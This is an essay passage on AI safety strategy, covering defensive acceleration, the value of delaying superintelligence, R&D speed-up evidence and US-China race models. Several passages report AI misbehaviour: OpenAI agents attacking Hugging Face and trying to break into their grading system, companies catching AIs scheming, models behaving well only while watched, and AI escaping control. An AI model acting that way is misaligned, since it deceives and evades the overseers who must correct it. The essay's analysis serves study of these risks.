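Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out the best-known version of defensive acceleration in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", where the "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic. His proposals include clean indoor air, software with mathematically proven security, and online tools that help people judge what is true. He argues that when defence is easier than attack, people can protect themselves without a powerful authority to decide who is dangerous. Because it doesn't rely on such an authority, his approach answers Bostrom's worry about a singleton better than most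 plans do.

The approach is strongest against criminals, terrorists and AI agents of limited ability. It offers less protection against a superintelligence, which might find attacks nobody had prepared for. Greenblatt and Larsen give such defences a fairly low priority under Plan C because people would soon have to hand control to much more capable AI anyway. Buterin himself wrote in 2025 that d/acc might not be enough if superintelligence came soon. As a fallback, he suggested building AI chips that would let governments cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two, which would require extensive political agreement.

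### AI as a normal technology

The case for resilience is simpler for people who do not expect a sudden jump to superintelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of applications, and the adoption of those applications. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, since owners first had to redesign them around it.

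On this view, people will have time to notice problems and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's intelligence from its power. They argue that a company would not give an unproven system control of anything important, and could limit a capable system with audits, access controls and automatic cut-offs. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and prefer to focus on accidents, misuse and harms such as inequality.

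Narayanan and Kapoor rank defences outside the model above alignment as a protection against misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about who will receive it, so it cannot distinguish advertising from fraud. An email provider has more information and can block the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most sharply with Todd over access to the most capable models. Todd wants AI companies to guard these models closely. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on the same few systems, so that a single flaw could do damage everywhere. They prefer open competition, better evidence about how people use AI, and policies that would still help if their forecast were wrong.

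Their account of adoption is plausible, and Irving partly agrees with it. He thinks that if all new training stopped, the economy could keep growing for years as people learned to use existing models. He also expects superintelligence soon. Both can be true because hospitals and factories may adopt AI slowly while AI companies immediately use it to build better AI. Amodei says this is already happening, and it is the roadmap's greatest concern. Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to contain a system that became dangerous inside the company that built it.

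Work on resilience can proceed without settling this dispute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reported in July 2026 that new models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Operators need to fix those flaws faster whether AI progress takes three years or thirty.

### What the Singapore Consensus adds

The Singapore document is a useful check on these lists because more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, who spoke for themselves rather than their employers. The document divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and societal resilience. The 2026 edition made resilience a separate area because growing misuse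 and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

| Kind of work | Todd | Singapore Consensus | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | First on the list | Central to two of the four areas | Limits on AI in use matter more than alignment |
| Outside checks | Tests by an independent body | Secure access for outside evaluators, shared incident reports | Reports of incidents and of how people use AI |
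| Cyber and biological defence | Most detail on pandemics | Faster software repairs, screening of DNA orders | Main answer to misuse |
| Models anyone can download | Against releasing everything | Safeguards that are hard to remove | Against tight restrictions |
| Concentration of power | A separate priority | Not among the policy areas | A reason to avoid tight restrictions |
| Slowing AI down | Prepare now | Policy left out, but tools for verification included | Against drastic limits |

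All three lists include outside scrutiny of AI and stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. They differ most on matters that would shift power between companies or countries. The Singapore Consensus deliberately focuses on research that rivals can share with little harm to their own interests, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. This focus makes agreement easier but leaves out some of the questions that divide governments most.

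Their list is also broader than Todd's in some ways. It includes sexual images made without consent and chatbots that encourage vulnerable users' harmful beliefs, problems that are already hurting people. It also includes chips that could let a company or state prove it was keeping its commitments without revealing its secrets. A treaty might well need such chips, but scientists can develop them without one.

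### Staff and money

Alignment and resilience work both depend on a small but fast-growing field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in September 2025 and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Adding up the active organisations it lists gives these totals by type:

| Type of work | Full-time staff |
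|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Theory and provable safety | 13 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Other technical work | 255 |
| Governance | 223 |
| Policy and strategy research | 161 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Other non-technical work | 26 |

The figures are rough because each entry counts under a single heading. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's technical safety staff appear under interpretability, although some probably work on control. One reader suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher, since earlier estimates had kept rising when revised. Still, the figures support Irving's claim that theory is neglected. If Resolution reaches even 40 staff, it will be three times as large as the entire theory category was in 2025.

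AI companies employ many more people on other work than on safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large companies, and less than 1% at one of them.

Money is growing much faster than staff. The field's largest funder gives its own figures in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026):

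| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution. According to Resolution, $52 million of that depends on how well it recruits and how much compute it needs. Governments give less. With its partners, UK AISI has raised £27 million for alignment research and announced 60 grants.

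Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for 13 funders that total about $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving. The next largest sum is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation focuses on biological and cyber resilience, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people, but by November it had not published a list of its resilience grants.

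More of the money may soon come from fortunes made in AI. The technology news site TNW cites a projection that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could give away about $37 billion a year. TNW warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors valued them. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving tries to limit one such conflict of interest by donating its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity.

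### Does a portfolio spread effort too thinly?

Eleven priorities are a lot for a few thousand people, and a project with half the staff it needs may achieve nothing. Coefficient Giving says it is limited more by a shortage of its own staff than by money, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A new organisation often has to recruit experienced researchers from an existing one.

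Supporters can reply that variety is worth more when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose eight approaches each have a 10% chance of success and one success is enough. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 57%. Putting all the effort into one approach would do better only if it raised that approach's chance from 10% to more than 57%.

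But bets often share a weakness. Suppose all eight need AI to get good at automating research, which has a 50% chance of happening, and each bet then has a 20% chance of succeeding. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 42%. Resolution has this problem because it relies on automation throughout, and its founders admit that automation may not work in time. A good portfolio therefore needs some projects that would work even if automated research falls short, such as masks and other protective equipment.

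### Could safety research speed up AI?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Irving helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model how to behave. It became the main alignment technique and also made chatbots much more useful, which helped start the commercial race.

The roadmap has the same problem. Greenblatt and Larsen want AIs to get better at difficult conceptual questions so that the AIs can do safety research, but acknowledge that this could accelerate AI development. They argue that a company will need the ability before any safe handoff, and that training it directly might let the company stop at a lower level of general capability. Resolution plans to review its findings for possible misuse before publishing them.

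The risk that safety work speeds up AI development is greatest for methods that a company can quickly turn into a better product. It is much smaller for outside audits, pandemic defences or a proof that a training method is unsafe. Even for the riskier methods, safety researchers are few compared with the people working to bring advanced AI sooner, so most of the acceleration would happen without them. Their small numbers are less reassuring when a safety team makes a discovery that the whole industry can copy.

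### Could agreeable work miss what matters most?

Todd's first step removes any measure that an important group considers very harmful. If the most effective measure is a strict limit on compute, someone using this method might reject it because it would cost powerful companies a lot of money, and choose something less useful. His second step, which favours neglected work in the most dangerous scenarios, only partly corrects this because it comes after the first.

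His list is less vulnerable than the method because it includes an off switch, preparation for a slowdown and a bargain between countries. But these three items depend the most on politics. For example, nobody can build an off switch for the world's chips without the cooperation of chipmakers, and probably of governments.

AI developers also have to use the methods that safety research produces. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. It argues that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives for developers to use them. If an excellent alignment method made models much more expensive, for example, a careful company would adopt it, but its rivals might not.

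Greenblatt and Larsen address this problem when they ask what happens after the handoff. If alignment turns out to take few resources, the leading company can give its method to everyone. Otherwise it has to stay ahead of its rivals, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. A plan that starts without a political deal may therefore end up requiring one, or the use of force.

The best reply is that this work can make a deal more likely. Easier alignment would make compliance easier, and better verification would make promises easier to trust. If a company caught its AIs scheming against it, Greenblatt and Larsen say it should tell the public, keep records that rival companies and countries could check, and use the evidence to push for Plan A. They also warn that governments might not be convinced, and that companies might keep using systems they had repeatedly caught misbehaving.

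## How much safety extra time would buy

Every plan to slow AI down is based on the assumption that development will be safer after a delay. The first difference among the five positions is how much safer they expect it to be. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, the AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence until 2040, and MIRI expects to need decades. Bostrom has calculated that waiting more than a few years would usually do people alive today more harm than good.

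### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith's March 2026 essay on slowing AI, written in a personal capacity though he works at Anthropic, starts from the premise that people need time at each stage of AI development to learn how to build the next stage safely. AI systems that do safety research make each month more productive, but the number of months still matters.

He would rather have rules that apply at every level of capability than one long pause that ends when somebody solves alignment. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving up a level. Regulators could adjust that standard over time. For example, they might have to let approved projects move up sooner if secret ones were catching up. He expects the first few years of any slowdown to be the most valuable, because researchers would do the easiest work first.

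Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, mainly because algorithms keep improving. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers stopped, a secret project with a tenth of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a halt, since researchers would have less compute for experiments, but automated research could speed up progress again. He concludes that a large group of countries could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years.

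Restraint could also do harm. Carlsmith worries most that international controls would concentrate power, particularly if governments merged their AI projects or one country enforced the rules through military dominance. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. A badly designed slowdown could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. The world would also stay exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, while it waited.

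He still thinks governments and companies should try hard to gain the ability to slow down, and that even a limited or temporary slowdown could make a significant difference. But he disagrees with people who would abandon technical safety work to campaign for a ban. He also warns against maintaining a halt until somebody can prove that AI is safe, because each further year has downsides. His position therefore depends on how quickly safety would improve during the delay, which he judges mostly by intuition.

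### How fast AI is improving

How much an extra year would improve safety depends partly on how much AI would otherwise advance in that year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports how much the company's model, Claude, already helps to develop its successors.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Claude wrote over 80% of the code added in May 2026, and engineers added 8 times as much per day as in 2024 | Counts lines, not their value |
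| Staff survey | The median of 130 research staff estimated 4 times as much output with AI | People tend to overestimate such gains |
| Making a training program run faster | 3 times faster in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 (a skilled person needs 4–8 hours to reach 4 times) | Researchers fixed the goal and the scoring in advance |
| Choosing the next step in a research session | Claude's choice beat the researcher's 64% of the time | Covers only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

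The result depends heavily on which cases are chosen. When Anthropic repeated the test on cases where the researcher had made a strong move, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time (last row).

The figure for code is also hard to interpret. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that engineers could be producing eight times as much code either because AI makes coding at least 23 times faster and the extra code adds little, or because AI makes coding only modestly faster and the extra code is very useful. Surveys don't resolve this. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

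METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence because outsiders did the analysis. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

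The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Comparing trends can show that progress sped up, but not why. METR's explanation rests largely on evidence readers can't see, because Anthropic removed most of what the team found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

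Even with faster progress, today's models may not yet be catastrophically dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but adds that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers:

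1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. AI is speeding up only the algorithms, so they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
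3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too. He notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

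The extrapolation assumes that AI will improve at research judgement as well as at tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024 but warns that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. METR tested some of this work for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

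Well-informed people still disagree by about a decade on AI timelines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, with about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

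Patel changed position largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check, so the new position depends heavily on whether the same methods work in other fields. If Patel is right, a one-year delay would add about 50% to the time left before AI matches the best AI researchers. If Erdil's median is right, safety researchers will have more than a decade even without a slowdown.

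### Whether researchers would use the time well

Extra time helps only if researchers can use it to make systems safer. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face shows what researchers have to fix. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Amodei cites that investigation and describes a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

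One incident can prove that a failure is possible and give researchers a concrete case to study, but it can't show how common the failure is or whether another year of work would prevent it. This incident is also ambiguous evidence about timing. Researchers learned of the behaviour while the damage was still small, which supports Amodei's view that current models are worth studying, but they learned of it from an attack on a real company rather than from a test.

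Controlled experiments can show whether a particular fix works. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compares the behaviour of older Claude models trained in several ways. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the test didn't involve giving advice. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

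The comparison suggests that good behaviour carries over better when a model learns the reasons for it than when it practises for the test. The researchers chose the training themselves, so they can be fairly confident that it caused the difference, but much less confident that it would work on a far more capable model or on one that knew when it was being tested.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Irving saw the same pattern years earlier, when Sparrow answered questions politely but wrote racist poems. Lindsey's judgement is based on a team's experience, so it doesn't show how often training fails or which method is at fault. But it is broader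 than the result of a single experiment, and it comes from people with good access to the models and little reason to exaggerate their company's failures.

The two accounts are compatible. Most training may carry over badly while a few methods carry over well. If so, extra time is valuable because researchers can use it to find those methods. But they might also keep finding methods that work on each generation of models and fail on the next.

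AI could make the search faster. *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

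The experiment shows that AI can already do some safety research when the goal is measurable. METR's failed attempt to get useful evaluations from AI suggests that AI can't yet do the parts that require judgement, and those parts may be most of the problem. If so, a year of faster AI research would bring much less than a year's worth of extra safety. That would make a slowdown more valuable, because it would hold back capabilities while the work that requires judgement caught up.

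### What a year of delay costs

If superintelligence would save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that an aligned superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Kokotajlo compared even Plan A to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

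His simplest model considers only people now alive and asks whether to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result is less drastic than it looks, because launching later is also an option and the risk may be lower by then. The decision then depends on how fast the risk falls.

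By Carlsmith's figures, about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose that superintelligence would end all these deaths if it didn't cause extinction. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, so the delay saves more of the people now alive than it loses if it cuts the chance by more than about 0.75 points.

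The exact reduction required is slightly smaller when the risk is high, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. With an initial risk of 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 19.4%. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve reductions of this size each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

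If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, about 30 million people would die because of a year's delay. Better medicine from weaker AI would also reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting. The calculation treats every death alike, although most people who die in a given year are old. Treating deaths alike is reasonable if superintelligence would give both old and young many more centuries, but not if it would add only a few years. The calculation also assumes that everyone waits, and it leaves out outcomes such as permanent tyranny.

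Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is one divided by the 40 years that people have left on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high. Only 0.75% of today's population will die in the next year. Much of the difference between the two figures is probably due to age, since today's population is fairly young and its death rate will rise as the same people grow older. The lower figure therefore suits a delay of a few years, but a delay of decades needs a higher one.

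If future generations count, a delay needs to reduce the risk from AI by less to be worthwhile. The 60 million deaths in a year of waiting are a terrible loss, but humanity can still have a long future after them, whereas extinction would end it. The main danger of waiting is then that something other than AI destroys humanity in the meantime. Carlsmith puts that chance at 0.1% a year, so a delay has to cut the risk from AI by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The required cut would be larger if other dangers grew, for example because AI made biological weapons easier to build.

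A simplified version of Bostrom's timing model shows how much these choices matter. Let *m* be the yearly loss from waiting, *P* the chance that a launch causes extinction, and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces *P*. The chance of surviving both a wait of *t* years and the launch is e<sup>−*mt*</sup>(1 − *P*), and it is highest when

*P* = *m* / (*m* + *k*)

If safety work halves the risk each year, *k* is about 0.69. With *m* at 0.75%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 1.1%, which takes 4.2 years from a starting risk of 20%. The table gives the best delay for other values, with the same starting risk.

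| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Present people, 2.5% lost a year | Present people, 0.75% lost a year | Humanity's future, 0.1% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 7.1 years |
| 10% | 0.4 years | 10 years | 29 years |
| 3% | None | 0.4 years | 60 years |

In the first two columns of results, the longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, as Bostrom found. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes it pointless for people who will die before it ends. In the last column, slow progress is a reason to wait for decades, although Carlsmith doubts that anyone could enforce such a long halt.

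In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom generally favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which resembles the late pause in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says in a preface that he set aside the analysis of existential risk to save space, and that it would matter to an overall judgement. In an earlier paper, he found that very long delays could be best if they made humanity's survival more likely.

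### One or two years, or decades

By this arithmetic, Amodei's one or two years would be well worth the wait. About 1.5% of people now alive would die during a two-year delay. If the delay cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, the benefit would be several times the loss, or about twice the loss with Bostrom's higher death rate. It is harder to say whether the world should then stop waiting.

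Amodei expects rapid gains because he considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". MIRI doubts that lessons from these models will hold for systems too strong to correct. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues support Amodei's claim that researchers can learn from current models, but they don't test whether those lessons will hold for much stronger ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares would use a halt in AI development to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the technique and create the enhanced people, who would then do the research at the speed of biological brains. Copying a human brain in software might eventually be faster, but fewer than 500 people work directly on that. The plan therefore needs a halt far longer than the few years Carlsmith is fairly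 confident governments could enforce.

Some results would help to decide between these views:

- **Training that lasts.** Developers could fix an alignment method in advance and use it unchanged on several generations of models, while outside auditors tested each one in situations the developers had not seen. If good behaviour carried over every time, Amodei's estimate would look much better. If each generation needed a new fix, one or two years would probably be too short.
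- **Successful predictions.** Researchers could examine a model's internal workings and predict how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation before anyone tried it. Repeated success would answer part of MIRI's objection, because it would show understanding and not just good behaviour so far.
- **Useful safety research by AI.** If models began to design evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use, each year of delay would buy much more safety work. If models kept improving only at tasks with clear answers, capabilities would pull further ahead.
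- **Fewer serious incidents.** A fall in attacks and sabotage as agents became more capable and more widely used would suggest that safety work was keeping up, provided that companies reported incidents honestly.

The first result would not persuade everyone, since a model that recognised the audits could behave well only while it was being watched. Successful predictions would be harder to dismiss, but researchers can't yet make them reliably. A modest slowdown would let researchers run more of these tests before the systems became too powerful to correct.

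## Whether rivals would restrain themselves and could check each other

Extra time helps only if all the leading developers slow down, and the usual objection to a halt is that they won't, because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop building more powerful AI. If China keeps its promise, the United States could secretly continue and reach superintelligence alone. If China cheats, the United States has even more reason to continue, because otherwise it would fall behind. China faces the same choice, so continuing looks better for each country whatever the other does. Both therefore continue, although both might have preferred a halt that held.

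The objection assumes that a country gains by continuing alone. That may be wrong if superintelligence could destroy the country that builds it.

### When continuing pays

A simple illustration shows what the decision depends on. A government knows that its rival has halted. Let *V* be what the government would gain by winning, *L* what it would lose in a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that continuing causes one. A mutual halt is worth zero, and continuing is worth

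(1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*

Continuing is therefore the better choice only if *V*/*L* is greater than *q*/(1 − *q*). That threshold is 0.25 when the risk is 20% and about 0.05 when it is 5%. If a government thinks catastrophe would be ten times as bad as victory would be good, its ratio is 0.1, so it should halt if it puts the risk at 20% and continue if it puts it at 5%.

Even a government that would rather halt may race if it expects its rival to. To see why, set *V* at 1, *L* at 10 and *q* at 20%. Suppose that losing the race to the rival costs 5. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe rises to 25%, and each has an even chance of winning if they avoid it. The government's expected results are then:

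| The government's choice | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | −6 |
| Race | −1.2 | −4 |

The government does better by matching its rival, whether the rival halts or races. A mutual race can therefore continue even though both governments would prefer a mutual halt, because neither wants to be the only one that stops. With these numbers, the government should halt only if it is more than about 63% sure that its rival will too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues, without the arithmetic, that restraint is rational only for a country that is confident enough that its rival is also constrained.

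Confidence isn't enough if the risk is 5%, because continuing alone is then worth 0.45. But inspections could still deter cheating. If a cheat who gets caught loses the project and incurs a penalty of 1, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection is above about 31%. With a larger penalty, weaker inspections would be enough.

### A model of the race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, develop this reasoning into a fuller model. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control and ruins everyone. A state that pauses makes its own AI completely safe but is less likely to win. Four variables determine what each state should do:

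- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser is just as well off as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of catastrophe, *C*, compares the harm of uncontrolled superintelligence with the benefit of winning safely. At 3, the harm is three times as large as the benefit.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, reflects doubts about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead or a burst of speed counts for less.

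Different values produce four "strategic worlds":

| World | Stable outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe would be so bad that racing isn't worthwhile |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to do what the other does |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other state races | The leader can afford caution, but the state behind sees a chance to overtake |
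| Preemption | Both race | Each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe |

Let *p* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, *s* the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>)*p*/(1 − *s*) − 1

and should pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)*p*/(1 − *s*) − 1

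For two equal states with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The Trust world lies between them, and there a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. The second threshold is much higher because a state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, since its rival is still racing.

Smaller stakes make restraint easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Uncertainty also makes restraint easier, because a state that isn't sure it can win by sprinting has less reason to sprint. If *σ* instead rises to 0.2, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

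Roussel and colleagues say the temptation to race is greatest when the states are neck and neck. An essay in *Lawfare* argues that the United States should race less if China has caught up. The model's formulas give the essay some support. Racing is the only stable outcome until *C* reaches 1.6 if the states are equal, but until *C* reaches about 2.8 if one state has a lead that gives it a 73% chance of winning. The leader knows that the state behind has more to gain by racing while the leader pauses.

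Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get an agreement that binds both countries. This is less of a problem if Chinese companies rely on copying American models, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues, because the United States could then move first with less risk. That would not hold if Chinese researchers could make the same progress themselves.

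The model's assumptions are more optimistic than they look, because when both states "pause", one of them still wins the race, with no risk at all. If pausing instead meant that nobody won and was worth nothing to either side, as in the simple illustration, catastrophe would have to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good before a state would pause alongside its rival. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications, including that there are only two states, that they choose only once, and that domestic politics plays no part. They expect that more competitors would make restraint harder.

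They argue that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government fears a loss of control more than a rival's victory. Their examples also include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

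### Three ways a plan can fail

A much gloomier account of competition comes from Amadori, in *The Three Filters*. Amadori works for ControlAI but is writing in a personal capacity. The essay argues that superintelligence would let its owner take over the world cheaply and permanently, so every powerful state has to get it first or stop everyone else. At each moment, a developer can gain a little by cutting one more corner, and that one corner probably won't be what causes disaster. Under this pressure, Amadori expects almost every plan to fail at one of three "filters":

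1. **War.** A state that expects to lose the race has little reason to stop at covert sabotage. It might attack the other country's electrical grid, support a coup or invade, and the conflict could become nuclear.
2. **Extinction.** Companies make AI only as safe as it has to be for people to use it. Programmers will put up with a system that sometimes cheats as long as they usually catch it. That standard offers little protection against rare failures, or against failures at new tasks such as taking over AI research.
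3. **Permanent dictatorship.** If a careful company is about to succeed, its own government will probably take over the project, or a foreign government will steal it. Whoever ends up controlling an obedient superintelligence could then rule forever.

Solving alignment would get the world past the second filter but not the third. Racing to secure a national lead makes the first filter more dangerous. Amadori concludes that a good outcome needs enough international coordination to slow or stop work on superintelligence, and wide public understanding of the danger.

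The filters are a useful checklist, and many plans do address only one of them. But the claim that competition defeats nearly everything else depends on the winner gaining total control, and on governments believing this early enough to act. If the winner's advantage is smaller, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect, a losing state has much less reason to start a war. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, although some people urged it to. This is only partly reassuring, because the bomb offered far less power than Amadori expects from superintelligence.

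Fear of catastrophe also limits how far competitors will go. Amadori accepts that even the least careful developer will stop cutting corners at some point, but sees no reason to think that point will be safe. The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests that how far competitors go depends on how bad leaders think a loss of control would be, so evidence of danger could change their behaviour.

The essay's claim that all alignment work is capabilities work is too broad. Amadori argues that capabilities are easier to measure than safety, so companies can use any new understanding of AI to improve capabilities faster. This argument holds for methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but not for a proof that a training method is unsafe.

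Amadori's solution also has to work under competition. A treaty gives each member a reason to cheat, and a body strong enough to prevent cheating could itself become dangerous. Amadori answers that everyone must know at all times that nobody is trying to build superintelligence. This standard is extremely demanding, and whether governments can get near it depends on verification.

### Counting and locating chips

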